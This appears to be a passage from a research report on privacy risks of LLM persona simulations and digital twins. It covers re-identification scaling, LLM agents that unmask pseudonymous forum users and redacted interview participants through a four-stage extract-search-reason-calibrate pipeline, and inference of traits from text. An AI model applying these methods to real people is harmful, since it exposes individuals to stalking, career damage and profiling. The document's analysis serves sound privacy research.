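A technique that reliably identifies people in a group of a hundred may fail in a country. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) estimate how quickly accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows. If four people fit the same facts, an attacker who picks one at random has a 25 percent chance of being right. The expected accuracy is the average of these chances over everyone. Their formula predicts it from how much information the facts carry on average and how unevenly that information is distributed.

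If a technique is right 99 percent of the time among 100 people and 80 percent among 1,000, the formula predicts that it will be right about 21 percent of the time among 10,000. The researchers checked the formula against 476 accuracy curves from different techniques and datasets. When they used a tenth of the population to predict accuracy for the whole, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching and 10 for machine-learning methods. Identifying authors by their writing style became much less accurate beyond 100 to 1,000 candidates. But the formula predicts that one face-recognition system could identify 62 percent of people on earth from a single photograph.

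The scaling law also shows that the average number of bits doesn't determine how accurately people can be identified. With an average of 40 bits, the predicted accuracy can be anywhere from 45 to 99 percent, because some people have rare combinations of facts and others have common ones. The range is this wide even though, by a common rule of thumb, 33 bits are enough to identify anyone in the world. The table for Orrell avoids this problem by using the frequency of his own traits. People with rare traits can still be identified when the average is low.

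### A persona built from many small facts

A detailed persona prompt is more like a Netflix record than a row in a hospital table, because it has no fixed set of quasi-identifiers. Almost any detail about a childhood, an illness or a job could be known to someone, so removing the name, birth date and postcode may leave enough to single out the target. Changing a few details is also weak protection, since the Netflix attack still worked when two of eight films were wrong.

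Orrell's colleagues could recognise him from the description without a database, because they know about his nineteen years on the bus and his quarrel with the commissioners. Voter lists don't contain these facts, so a stranger would need another source that connects them to his name. Until recently, finding such a source in ordinary text took a skilled investigator hours, but language models can now do much of that work.

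An operator can also make the search easier by revealing where the targets came from. If a company says that its simulations represent 500 of its employees, the search starts from 500 people instead of 340 million. Three facts that each fit one employee in eight would then supply nine bits, enough to reduce the expected number of candidates to about one. A colleague who knows that Orrell took part can also rule out that the matching description belongs to someone outside the panel, so the insurer's defence wouldn't apply.

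## Re-identifying people from free text and simulated answers

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues showed that language models can identify who wrote pseudonymous forum posts. Three studies have apparently identified people from redacted interviews, the kind of material used to build the most faithful simulations. It is less clear whether someone could identify the target from a simulation's answers alone.

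### Matching people by what they write

The classical attacks needed data in a fixed format. Narayanan and Shmatikov could compare ratings on Netflix and IMDb because both sites listed titles, scores and dates. Forum posts can contain just as many identifying details, but a person had to read the posts to find them. This protected most people who posted under a pseudonym, because few were worth the effort.

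Researchers need to know users' real identities to test an attack, so Lermen and colleagues started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, personal web addresses and other details that would directly identify the person, but kept facts such as a city, a university or a hobby. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user, at a cost of one to four dollars per person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67 percent), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name for nearly all the others, which amounts to a precision of 90 percent.

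It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the search engine. The team therefore also built a more controlled attack, which matches profiles between two fixed collections in four stages:

1. Extract: a language model turns each person's posts into a short summary of facts, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. Search: a program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and finds the candidates with the closest embeddings.
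3. Reason: a language model compares the closest candidates (the top 100 in the Hacker News test) with the person sought and picks one or none. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the attack ranks its matches by how likely they are to be right and discards those below a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer identifications, but more of them are correct.

The table shows recall when 99 percent of the identifications were right. The classical method is an adapted version of the Netflix attack.

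| Test | Candidates | Four-stage attack | Classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a LinkedIn profile to the same person's Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| From a Reddit user's older posts to their newer ones | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |
| From a Reddit user's posts in one film forum to their posts in others | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The LinkedIn test starts with a known person and looks for their pseudonymous account, as a stalker or a suspicious employer might. The reasoning stage made the biggest difference in this test, since recall without it was 4.4 percent.

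The film test gave a much weaker result because the profiles contained only opinions on films, and nearly half of the users had just one film in common between their two profiles. With the threshold set for 90 percent precision, the attack found 3 percent of users whose profiles shared one film and 48 percent of those whose profiles shared ten or more. An attack on an interview transcript would similarly depend on how much of the person's story is also public.

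Lermen and colleagues warn that their tests may overstate recall. People who link a forum account to their real name probably reveal more about themselves than people who want to stay anonymous, and two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than someone's official and secret accounts would. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, though the team doubts that this explains the results, because the results improved when the models had more time to reason. The team expects the rate of wrong names to be similar in real attacks, since a careful attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often.

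### When most searches have no match

Precision can fall sharply outside the tests above, even if the rate of wrong names stays the same. Nearly everyone sought in those tests could be found, but in practice many people have no public profile that fits, and any name the attack gives for them is wrong.

Suppose an attack finds 67 percent of the people who can be found, as the agent did on Hacker News, and gives a wrong name in 7.4 percent of all queries (25 of 338), whether or not there is a match. Out of 1,000 queries:

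| Queries with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 670 | 74 | 90% |
| One in ten | 67 | 74 | about 48% |
| One in a hundred | 7 | 74 | about 8% |

When only one query in ten has a match, the attack is wrong slightly more often than it is right. Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

```
                          π · TPR
precision = ───────────────────────────────────
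             π · TPR + π · FMR + (1 − π) · FPIR

π     share of queries that have a match
TPR   share of matchable queries with the right name (recall)
FMR   share of matchable queries with a wrong name
FPIR  share of unmatchable queries with any name
```

The example sets both error rates, FMR and FPIR, to 7.4 percent. In practice they can differ, for instance if the attack picks a lookalike more often when the right person is missing.

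An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. On the split Reddit profiles, Lermen and colleagues estimate that their attack could keep 90 percent precision and still find 9 percent of users even if only one query in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is fragile because it requires the attack to return a false match for no more than about one in a million queries that have no true match, and the team tested only about 5,000 such queries. Even if none of those produced a false match, the true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, which would reduce precision to under 2 percent. The team notes that its estimates vary widely when matches are this rare.

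When a panel is known to consist of a company's employees, base rates don't protect its members, because every twin corresponds to someone on the staff list.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Among published cases, redacted interviews most closely resemble the data behind a digital twin. In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, including 125 with scientists. As in the Stanford study, an AI interviewer followed a script and added its own questions. Anthropic had redacted some details, and the script for the general workforce included a promise to participants that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

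The interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent research project. Such a description is an unusually good quasi-identifier because published research carries its authors' names. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that 24 of the 125 scientists mentioned published work, and used a model with web search to look for it. In six cases, the search found a publication that matched the scientist's description on details such as the methods, timeline and team. Li checked these matches by hand. Some were single-author theses, which identified the scientist outright, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the choice. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

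Lermen and colleagues used their own agent to try to identify 33 of the scientists. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right. In the other two cases, the transcript contradicted the academic profile of the person named. The published data doesn't include the participants' identities, so the nine matches, like Li's six, are judgements that can't be checked against it.

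Some participants had criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their technical skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow, so being named could damage their careers. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Their consent is a good answer to objections to the release itself, but a weaker one to participants who spoke freely because the interviewer had told them that nobody would attribute their words to them.

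Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. They accepted a match only if at least three of four separate runs produced the same name, which left 43 matches (3.4 percent of the interviews). This check removes unstable guesses, but a wrong name that the model produces consistently would still pass.

To measure accuracy, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then blocked the original forum from the search results. The five best models or settings each correctly named 47 to 48 percent of the people. Names that the six most reliable ones marked as high-confidence were correct 89 to 97 percent of the time, so an attacker could tell which results to trust.

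These people had sought publicity, so the figures don't apply to the general population. Occupation also affected how easy someone was to find. On average, the models confidently and correctly named about half of the professors but only 6 percent of the actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, subject and publications together identify one person, whereas many actors share the credits of a film. By that reasoning, a bus driver like Orrell should be harder to find than a professor, because few public pages describe his work.

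Three of the models could name 15 to 28 percent of the people from memory, so cutting off web search doesn't prevent re-identification. These models were given facts about a person and supplied the name. The experiments on memorisation did not settle the reverse question of how much a model would reveal about a person when given only a name.

Removing names from a transcript doesn't prevent re-identification. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the interviewee and ran a standard program that masks names, places and similar terms. At least one model still identified the interviewee in 85 percent of them, because the program masks little in phrases that combine, for example, a job description with a project and a time span. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing average accuracy from 75 to 34 percent, but several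 models dismissed the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. False details would also make a simulation based on the transcript less faithful.

Wrong identifications also cause harm. When the right person appeared in the search results but a model chose someone else, it usually named a specific individual, to whom the interviewee's statements were then wrongly attributed. Wen and Li report that *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that agents can work out identities during ordinary analysis, without being asked for a name. An operator who only asks a model to summarise transcripts could therefore learn who the participants are.

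### Writing style and other habits

These attacks rely mainly on what people say, whereas authorship recognition uses their writing style, such as how often they use words like "of" and "but", how they build sentences, and where they put commas. These habits can link two texts to the same author even when the texts have no facts in common.

The main difficulty is separating style from topic. A program may rate two posts about fishing as similar because both mention bait. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) describes a method that trains a program on sets of three Reddit posts. Two are by the same author in different conversations, and the third is by someone else in one of those conversations. The program learns to place the same author's posts closer together, so it can't succeed by matching topics.

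Writing style alone identifies people best in small groups. Lermen and colleagues note that a long-running series of authorship competitions uses collections of around 100 authors, and Rocher and colleagues found that accuracy drops steeply in much larger groups. A few unusual facts are more useful than style for finding one person among millions, but style might be enough to identify someone in a panel of 500 employees.

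Other habits can be even more distinctive. In 2021, McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a program to recognise chess players by their moves. Given 100 games by a player, it could identify them among thousands of candidates with 98 percent accuracy. A chess engine that imitated a player closely enough might therefore reveal that player's identity, even if its operator never named them.

How easily a written simulation can be traced to its target depends largely on whether the model reproduces the person's style. Abbas tested this indirectly. He gave a program that compares writing styles 500 words by a human author and two continuations, one by the same author and one by a language model asked to match their style. The program picked the genuine continuation about four times out of five. It was always right for transcripts of speech but barely better than chance for academic prose. The models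 he tested, GPT-4o and a version of Llama, are old, and current ones may imitate better. A simulation can also predict a person's opinions without any of their style, since bullet-point summaries worked almost as well as full interviews in the Stanford study.

### Whether a simulation's answers expose its source

Suppose an outsider can question Orrell's twin but can't see his transcript. The simplest approach is to interview the twin. If it replies that it has driven a school bus for nineteen years and fell out with the commissioners after a flood, the outsider has a new transcript and can search for a person who matches it. The invented sister would be a false lead, but a model that has several true details may still identify Orrell.

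A simulation reveals more about some topics than others when questioned directly. In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 people, wrote 50 conversations for each and had models condense the conversations into a reusable description of each person. Agents given a description answered 43 to 56 percent of questions about the person correctly. In the setup with the highest overall score, they correctly answered 76 percent of questions about communication style but only 33 percent about demographic facts such as name, age and birthplace, which are more useful for finding someone.

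An operator can prevent this kind of interview by allowing only multiple-choice questions. The outsider then has to infer the hidden data from many small answers, which is called reconstruction.

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that inaccurate answers about a database can still expose its data if there are enough of them. For example, a database might record which of 100 patients have a certain disease. An attacker can ask how many patients in any group have it, and each answer is off by at most two. After asking about every possible group, the attacker looks for a list of 100 guesses, one per patient, that fits all the answers.

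Any such list must be nearly right. Among the patients it wrongly marks as ill, the true number of ill patients is zero, but the number according to the list is the size of the group. Both numbers must be within two of the database's answer, so the group has at most four members. The same reasoning applies to patients wrongly marked as healthy, so the list is right about at least 92 of the 100 patients. Asking about every group would take 2¹⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim showed that far fewer are enough if the errors are well below the square root of the number of patients.

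A simulation also gives imperfect answers that depend on hidden data, but the proof doesn't apply to it directly, because nothing limits its errors and no formula connects a transcript to a view on gun permits. An attacker gains little by repeating a question, since a simulation tends to repeat its mistakes, but new questions help, especially well-chosen ones.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, showed that an outsider can infer people's preferences from the behavior of AI assistants that remember them. In their example, an outsider asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet and gets vegetarian suggestions. The outsider then asks the assistant to arrange catering, to see whether it chooses vegetarian food again. The attack scored 0.62 on a 0-to-1 scale that combines how many guesses were right with how much of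 the hidden information they covered. The best of seven older attacks scored 0.10. In a separate comparison with about 15 follow-ups each, the attack scored 0.65 when it adapted each request to the earlier answers and 0.28 when it used a fixed list. It recovered test users' preferences but not their names.

To link answers to a name, an outsider needs something to compare them with, such as a leaked file of the panel's real survey answers. Ordinary answers can work well as identifiers. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) counted how many people were unique in a sample from a Pew Research Center survey on economic inequality. Four demographic facts singled out 0.1 percent of them, eight survey answers singled out 18 percent, and all twelve together singled out 90 percent. A simulation's answers are less useful because many are wrong. If each is right 73 percent of the time,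 independently of the others, all eight will be right about 8 percent of the time. The outsider would have to ask the simulation more questions and look for the closest match instead of an exact one.

In the Stanford study, Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 people's answers to 150 questions. Suppose that, in a study of this size, a simulation matches 73 percent of the answers of its source, the person it simulates. That is about what they found for simulations given interviews and survey answers. Suppose also that it matches 50 percent of any other participant's answers, a figure invented for illustration. It then matches about 110 of the source's answers and, on average, 75 of a stranger's. If the questions are independent, the number of matches with strangers has a standard deviation of √(150 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6.1, so the source is 5.6 standard deviations above the average stranger and should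 be easy to pick out.

But survey answers are correlated. People's views on abortion, church and premarital sex tend to go together, so matching on all three may provide little more evidence than matching on one. If the 150 questions contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, the source's lead shrinks to about 2.5 standard deviations.

| Assumption | Source's lead over the average stranger | Strangers expected to score at least as high |
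|---|---|---|
| 150 independent questions, strangers match 50% | 5.6 standard deviations | almost none |
| Equivalent to 30 independent questions, strangers match 50% | 2.5 standard deviations | about 6 |
| Equivalent to 30 independent questions, strangers match 58% | 1.7 standard deviations | about 50 |

The last row is probably more realistic for strangers, because simulations lean towards common answers, and giving everyone the most common answer already matches 59 percent of answers in the Stanford data. The outsider would then have a shortlist instead of a name. A shortlist of 50 can still be dangerous to someone on it, since their sex, county and approximate age may be enough to identify them. An attacker could also shorten the list by giving rare answers more weight, as the Netflix attack did with rarely rated films.

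No published study appears to have tested whether an outsider can name a real person from a twin's answers alone. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) comes closest. It used a program to match responses to participants. One version, which used only embeddings of the responses, correctly matched 44 percent of the twins' responses, compared with 49 percent of the participants' own and 20 percent of those from a model without personal data. The twins therefore preserved much of what distinguished the participants from each other. But the program chose only among the study's participants, which is far easier than identifying a stranger.

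In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a program correctly identified which of 43 personas had written a simulated post or comment in 33 percent of cases, against 2 percent by chance. Outside language models, *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) tested a program that turns real records into artificial ones for safer release. An attack linked between a third and a half of the artificial records to the real ones they came from, depending on the dataset.

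The Stanford team already has the data for a more direct test. It could compare each simulation's answers with those of all 1,052 participants and count how often the closest match is the person being simulated. Repeating the test with that person left out would show how often the method produces a confident match to the wrong person.

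## When a simulated subgroup is small enough to expose its members

A persona prompt for a group may fit only two or three real people, even if the operator never had data about any of them.

Suppose a health authority asks a model to answer questions about vaccination as a nurse of a minority faith, a woman aged 40 to 44, in a particular county. The county has 50,000 adults. Half are women, 8 percent are aged 40 to 44, 2 percent belong to the faith and 5 percent are nurses. If these traits are independent, about two people fit:

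```
50,000 × 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 2
```

Two is the average number of women who fit the description, and the real number varies by chance. A woman who fits it has about a 14 percent chance of being the only one. If the prompt adds that she is divorced, as one woman in eight is, that chance rises to 78 percent.

In practice, the traits are linked. The conditions other than occupation leave 40 women, and the number of nurses among them depends on the county:

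| What links the traits | Share of the 40 who are nurses | Women left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 2 |
| Nine in ten of the county's nurses are women | 9% | about 4 |
| The faith runs the hospital and employs many of its own members | 30% | 12 |
| Few women of the faith take paid work | 0.5% | 0.2 |

In the last row, the description usually fits nobody, but a woman who does fit it has an 82 percent chance of being the only one. Links between traits therefore protect people who follow the local pattern and expose those who break it. An operator can't see this from the separate percentages and would have to count the people who have all the traits.

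Wang, Shan and Ku used census data to estimate how many American adults shared each survey respondent's description. With four facts (region, sex, age group and education), the typical respondent shared theirs with about 1.5 million adults. With ten facts, the number fell to 21,000, and for 13 percent of respondents it was below 1,000. The only location among those facts was one of four regions, which average about 65 million adults. If a persona included a county of 50,000 adults instead, and the matching people were spread evenly across the region, the 21,000 would shrink to about 16.

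The nurse's colleagues and congregation could recognise her without any such data, as Orrell's colleagues could recognise him. If the authority reports that one of the two nurses refuses vaccination, each nurse can also work out the other's answer from her own.

### Personas that fit a real person

A persona assembled from statistics may fit someone by coincidence. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained on published group results from about 40 countries, without individual records. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, drew basic facts from census distributions and had a language model write the rest of each persona. Profiles in Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas-USA collection can specify an exact age, an occupation and a postcode. One describes a widowed man of 67 with an arts degree in a San Diego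 postcode, and a real man may match it even though nobody copied the profile from him.

*Privasis* (2026) presents over a million generated records full of private details and reports that manual checks confirmed none corresponds to an actual person. That is difficult to establish, because nobody can compare a million profiles with everyone alive. The more modest claim that the generator didn't copy anyone would matter more.

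Other personas are copies of real people without their names. The sources in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) include 3,309 respondents to the General Social Survey, 1,079 film reviewers, and 5,027 online shoppers whose histories average 368 entries. Eight films were enough to single out nearly everyone in the Netflix data, so a shopping history of that length is probably unique. Wang, Shan and Ku found that survey records are also distinctive. In a Pew Research Center file of 6,878 people, ten demographic facts singled out 47 percent of their sample, and fifteen singled out 95 percent.

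*Synthia* (2025) builds personas from public posts on the social network Bluesky. Its developers removed names, addresses and contact details, replaced account identifiers with random codes and blurred the times of posts. These steps prevent a direct lookup, but Wen and Li's attack on interviews relied on what people said and usually still worked after a program masked names and places. A persona that condenses many posts should be harder to trace than the posts. Trying to trace a sample of personas to their accounts would show how much harder.

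Calling a persona "synthetic" doesn't show whether it resembles a real person by coincidence or because it copies their record. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) describes an attack on programs that learn from sensitive records to generate artificial ones. An attacker can approximate some of the real records by generating many artificial ones and looking for dense clusters.

### Groups whose members are all alike

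A statement about a group can also reveal something about every member without matching any of them to a record. In Sweeney's table, for example, both records that could belong to a neighbour listed hypertension. *ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, calls this the homogeneity problem. *A-COMPASS* (2026) calls the result attribute disclosure and distinguishes it from identity disclosure, the only kind that k-anonymity prevents.

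Everyone in a small group can have the same medical condition by chance. Machanavajjhala and colleagues imagine 60,000 patient records in groups of five, with three possible conditions unrelated to the patients' other traits. If the conditions are equally common, the chance that all five patients in a group have the same one is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. This would happen in about 148 of the 12,000 groups, exposing the conditions of about 740 people.

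With groups of ten, the same calculation predicts fewer than one uniform group. But *The Hardness and Approximation Algorithms for L-Diversity* (2009) points out that increasing the group size can't eliminate the problem, because k-anonymity sets no condition on the sensitive facts. Even a large group can share an opinion, since people often join a congregation or a party because they agree with it. If every member of a strict congregation refuses blood transfusions, reporting this reveals each member's position, even if there are ten thousand of them.

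The proposed remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive fact. One version measures this with entropy, which is higher when the values are more evenly spread:

```
−Σ p(s) · log p(s)  ≥  log ℓ

p(s) = share of the group with sensitive value s
```

A group with two cancer patients, one heart patient and one patient with a viral infection scores 2.8, almost as diverse as a group with three equally common conditions. A group in which 90 percent oppose a policy and 10 percent support it scores only 1.4, so anyone who knows that a person belongs to it can guess their view with some confidence.

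ℓ-diversity gives less protection against people with local knowledge. To be sure of someone's diagnosis, an attacker has to rule out ℓ−1 alternatives, and a neighbour may be able to rule out several. In an example from *Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (2007), a woman named Alice knows that the married couple across the street, Charlie and Hannah, have both gone to hospital. The published table gives Charlie a 2 in 5 chance of having flu. If Alice assumes that he would have caught it from his wife if she had it, the chance rises to 10 in 19.

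A disclosure can also be harmless if it only confirms what everyone already knew. Machanavajjhala and colleagues give the example of a clinic where most patients are known to have heart problems. They therefore compare what an observer believes before and after seeing the table. The same comparison works for a persona, provided its answer reflects evidence about the group and not just a stereotype the observer might believe.

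### Group privacy

Group privacy is the idea that privacy can protect groups as well as individuals. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) distinguishes "their" privacy, which is the sum of the members' individual interests, from "its" privacy, which belongs to the group as a whole. The second kind is like the weight of a pile, which can be heavy although everything in it is light.

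They argue that data analysis often creates the group it describes. For example, someone looking for children on a bus divides the passengers differently from someone looking for pensioners. A group can therefore lose privacy even if its members don't know anyone has grouped them. The nurses in the example have no organisation to speak for them, and a nurse who never gave anyone her data has no consent to withdraw.

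In a chapter of Taylor and colleagues' book, Nathaniel Raymond, a former aid worker, describes how such information can be dangerous without identifying anyone. In his hypothetical case, a public map shows which refugee camp has grown fastest, and an aid agency mentions on its blog that it helps former child soldiers at the camp with the most new arrivals. An armed group combines the two and attacks the camp to abduct the children. Neither source contains personal data, so checking them for names would not have revealed the danger.

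It is hard to give the subgroup itself a right to privacy, because it is unclear who would exercise that right for a group that exists only in someone's analysis. Taylor and colleagues note that the European Court of Human Rights doesn't let groups bring privacy complaints. The members' privacy is easier to defend, because particular people suffer the consequences. For example, a hospital manager might ask a simulated nurse representing two real nurses whether she would refuse to give vaccines. If the answer is yes, the manager might pass over both nurses for a job at the vaccination clinic, which would harm them even if neither would refuse.

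### Misportraying and flattening

Such errors are common. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025) tested four models on 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. The researchers recruited 3,200 people to answer open questions, either as members of a group or while imitating a group they didn't belong to. They collected 100 responses from each model for each identity and question, and checked whether these were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

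On the question of what it is like to have the identity in American society, four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders than to members of the group in 23 of them for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, they were significantly closer to the outsiders in 15 of 48 comparisons for white people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to fully see the crowds at the border. The researchers call this resemblance to outsiders misportrayal. They suggest it happens because writers seldom state their own identity, so text that names a group often comes from outsiders. They found no such effect when people and models judged whether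 a message was offensive.

The models also gave less varied answers than real group members on nearly every measure. Across 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five answer categories. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve this, because the output became incoherent before it was as varied in meaning as people's answers.

Those models date from 2023, but newer ones have related problems. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with real subgroups in Pew surveys. In real groups, the effects of two traits roughly add up. In the simulations, one trait alone explained the errors better than the two combined in 75 to 82 percent of cases, and a third trait made almost no difference. The models were most likely to ignore race and religion,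 which had the strongest influence on real opinions. A model told to be a nurse of a minority faith may therefore answer as it would for any nurse.

When models do take religion into account, they may get its effect backwards. In the data that Wang, Shan and Ku used, Catholics were 34 percentage points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income. Seven of eleven models showed atheists as more likely to say this.

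Self-descriptions can instead make too much of race. *A Tale of Two Identities*, by Venkit, Li and colleagues, audited personas from three models. According to Penn State, the study compared more than 1,500 personas with real people and found that the models overemphasised racial markers. Both results can be true, because a model can fill a self-description with racial clichés and still ignore race when choosing a survey answer.

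Flattening makes the homogeneity problem worse in a way ℓ-diversity can't detect. Even if a group's real members disagree, a model may give every simulated member the same opinion, and readers may then attribute it to everyone in the real group. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) warns against presenting a model's guess about a group as the group's own view. If the group consists of two nurses, doing so attributes an opinion to two people whom their colleagues can identify.

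### The cost of adding detail

Adding detail to a profile can reduce stereotyping. Bai and colleagues found that more detailed profiles produced simulated personalities that were more stable, easier to tell apart and closer to the patterns in real populations. But each added detail also reduces the number of people who fit the profile.

Invented details avoid this problem if the operator only wants variety. In three of the four models that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested, random personas with details such as a cat named George tended to produce the widest range of answers, ahead of prompts that specified race or gender. Such personas are useful for thinking of ways a product might go wrong.

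Synthetic personas don't make a simulation more accurate about real groups, however. Wang, Shan and Ku gave models eight of each respondent's survey answers and measured the share of real differences between groups that the models reproduced. The median across eleven models was 23 percent. Adding the respondent's real demographic record raised it to 42 percent, while adding a random synthetic persona with four facts lowered it to 18 percent. A persona with nine facts also made estimates of overall opinion less accurate than using no profile.

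An operator can still leave some facts out. Wang, Shan and Ku found that removing a fact mainly harmed comparisons based on that fact, so an operator who isn't comparing faiths has little reason to mention faith. Adding more demographic labels usually isn't worth the greater risk of exposing someone, since Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that extra labels barely improved the simulations' accuracy.

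Very small groups also have too few people to check a simulation against. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested only subgroups with at least 20 real respondents, and Wang, Shan and Ku required 30. To check whether the simulated nurse is accurate, a researcher would have to ask the two real nurses, which would make the simulation unnecessary.

### Whether a statistical persona concerns anyone

An operator might argue that a statistical persona concerns nobody in particular, and many privacy experts would partly agree. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 11 of 13 panel members agreed that revealing a sensitive fact counts as meaningful disclosure only if the fact is about someone in the dataset. They held that objecting to accurate predictions about anyone else requires a broader ethical framework. One member disagreed and one was uncertain.

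The reply is convincing when a persona fits someone by coincidence. If the simulated nurse says she has debts, that isn't evidence about either real nurse, because the model would have generated the same answer if neither existed. The reply fails if the operator uses the answer to make a decision about one of the real nurses, because the persona is then a profile of her.

When a persona is copied from a respondent, the reply fails even by the panel's standard. The respondent was in the dataset, and removing her name left her answers as one person's record rather than aggregate statistics.

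Privacy breaches are harder to judge in uniform groups. The discovery that smoking causes cancer reveals something about every smoker, including those who took part in no study, and hardly anyone would call it a breach of their privacy. A rule against all such statements would make medical research impossible. But this argument becomes less convincing as the group shrinks and more of the evidence comes from its own members. If the health authority had interviewed both nurses and built the persona from what they said, everything the persona accurately repeated from the interviews would have come from one of two women, and each would know which statements were the other's.

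## Profiling people through simulated answers

An operator who knows whom a twin represents can ask it about things that person never disclosed, without having to re-identify anyone. Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Its examples include predicting someone's work performance, finances, health, preferences, reliability or behaviour.

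Suppose a political campaign has a twin of a named woman, built from her interview, and asks it how she would vote. This fits the definition, because software processes her data to predict what she will do. Voting isn't among the examples, but the words "in particular" show that the list is incomplete, and a vote is a kind of behaviour anyway. Nor does the prediction have to be right. Other uses are less clear:

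| What the operator does | Profiling? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a model only her name and asks how she would vote | Probably | Her name is personal data, even if the model can only guess. |
| Asks a statistical persona of a woman her age | No | The description fits thousands of women and the answer concerns none in particular. |
| Enters that persona's answer next to her name | Yes | The answer is now a prediction about her. |
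| Asks 1,000 twins and keeps only the total | Arguable | The software predicts each person's vote, but the operator evaluates only the group. |
| Has a model write a comic speech in her voice | Probably not | It uses her data without trying to find out anything about her. |

### Inferring traits from ordinary text

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person from text that doesn't state it. In an example from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), someone complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 concludes that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

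The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and labelled eight traits by hand wherever the comments gave enough evidence. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5 percent of the labels, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 percent. Its first guesses were most accurate for sex (97.8 percent) and least accurate for income (62.5 percent), which had only 40 labels. For location, 86.2 percent were correct. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

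These scores cover only the labels that human readers were at least fairly certain of, about two of the eight traits per user. They measure how well a model infers traits from available evidence, but not how often it guesses wrongly when there is none. A twin that has to answer every question will often have to guess without evidence.

Masking obvious clues gave only limited protection. GPT-4 still got 55 percent of locations right after a commercial tool had removed places, names, dates and numbers. Accuracy fell from 85 to 44 percent for the traits that were easiest to infer from the comments, but only from 69 to 62 percent for the hardest, because those inferences depended on slang and context that the tool left in.

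Later studies extended the method to more traits and longer histories. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), GPT-4 agents inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) traced such inferences back to individual posts. Its program used GPT-4o and got the age or sex of 208 Reddit users right 84.6 percent of the time, typically citing about 3 percent of a user's posts as evidence. A model that saw only the cited posts was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent when it saw the same number of random posts. Rewriting a few posts could therefore give people some protection, but the rest of their history evidently contains clues too.

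Language models can also infer political views. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from their posts on other subjects. On a measure that combines precision and recall, where random guessing scores about 0.5, it scored 0.80 for Reddit users and 0.69 for users of a debating site. Posts about religion revealed more than posts about sport or music. The Reddit users were easier to classify than people with mixed views would be, because the researchers had chosen people whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) found that personality is harder to infer from Reddit comments than age or gender.

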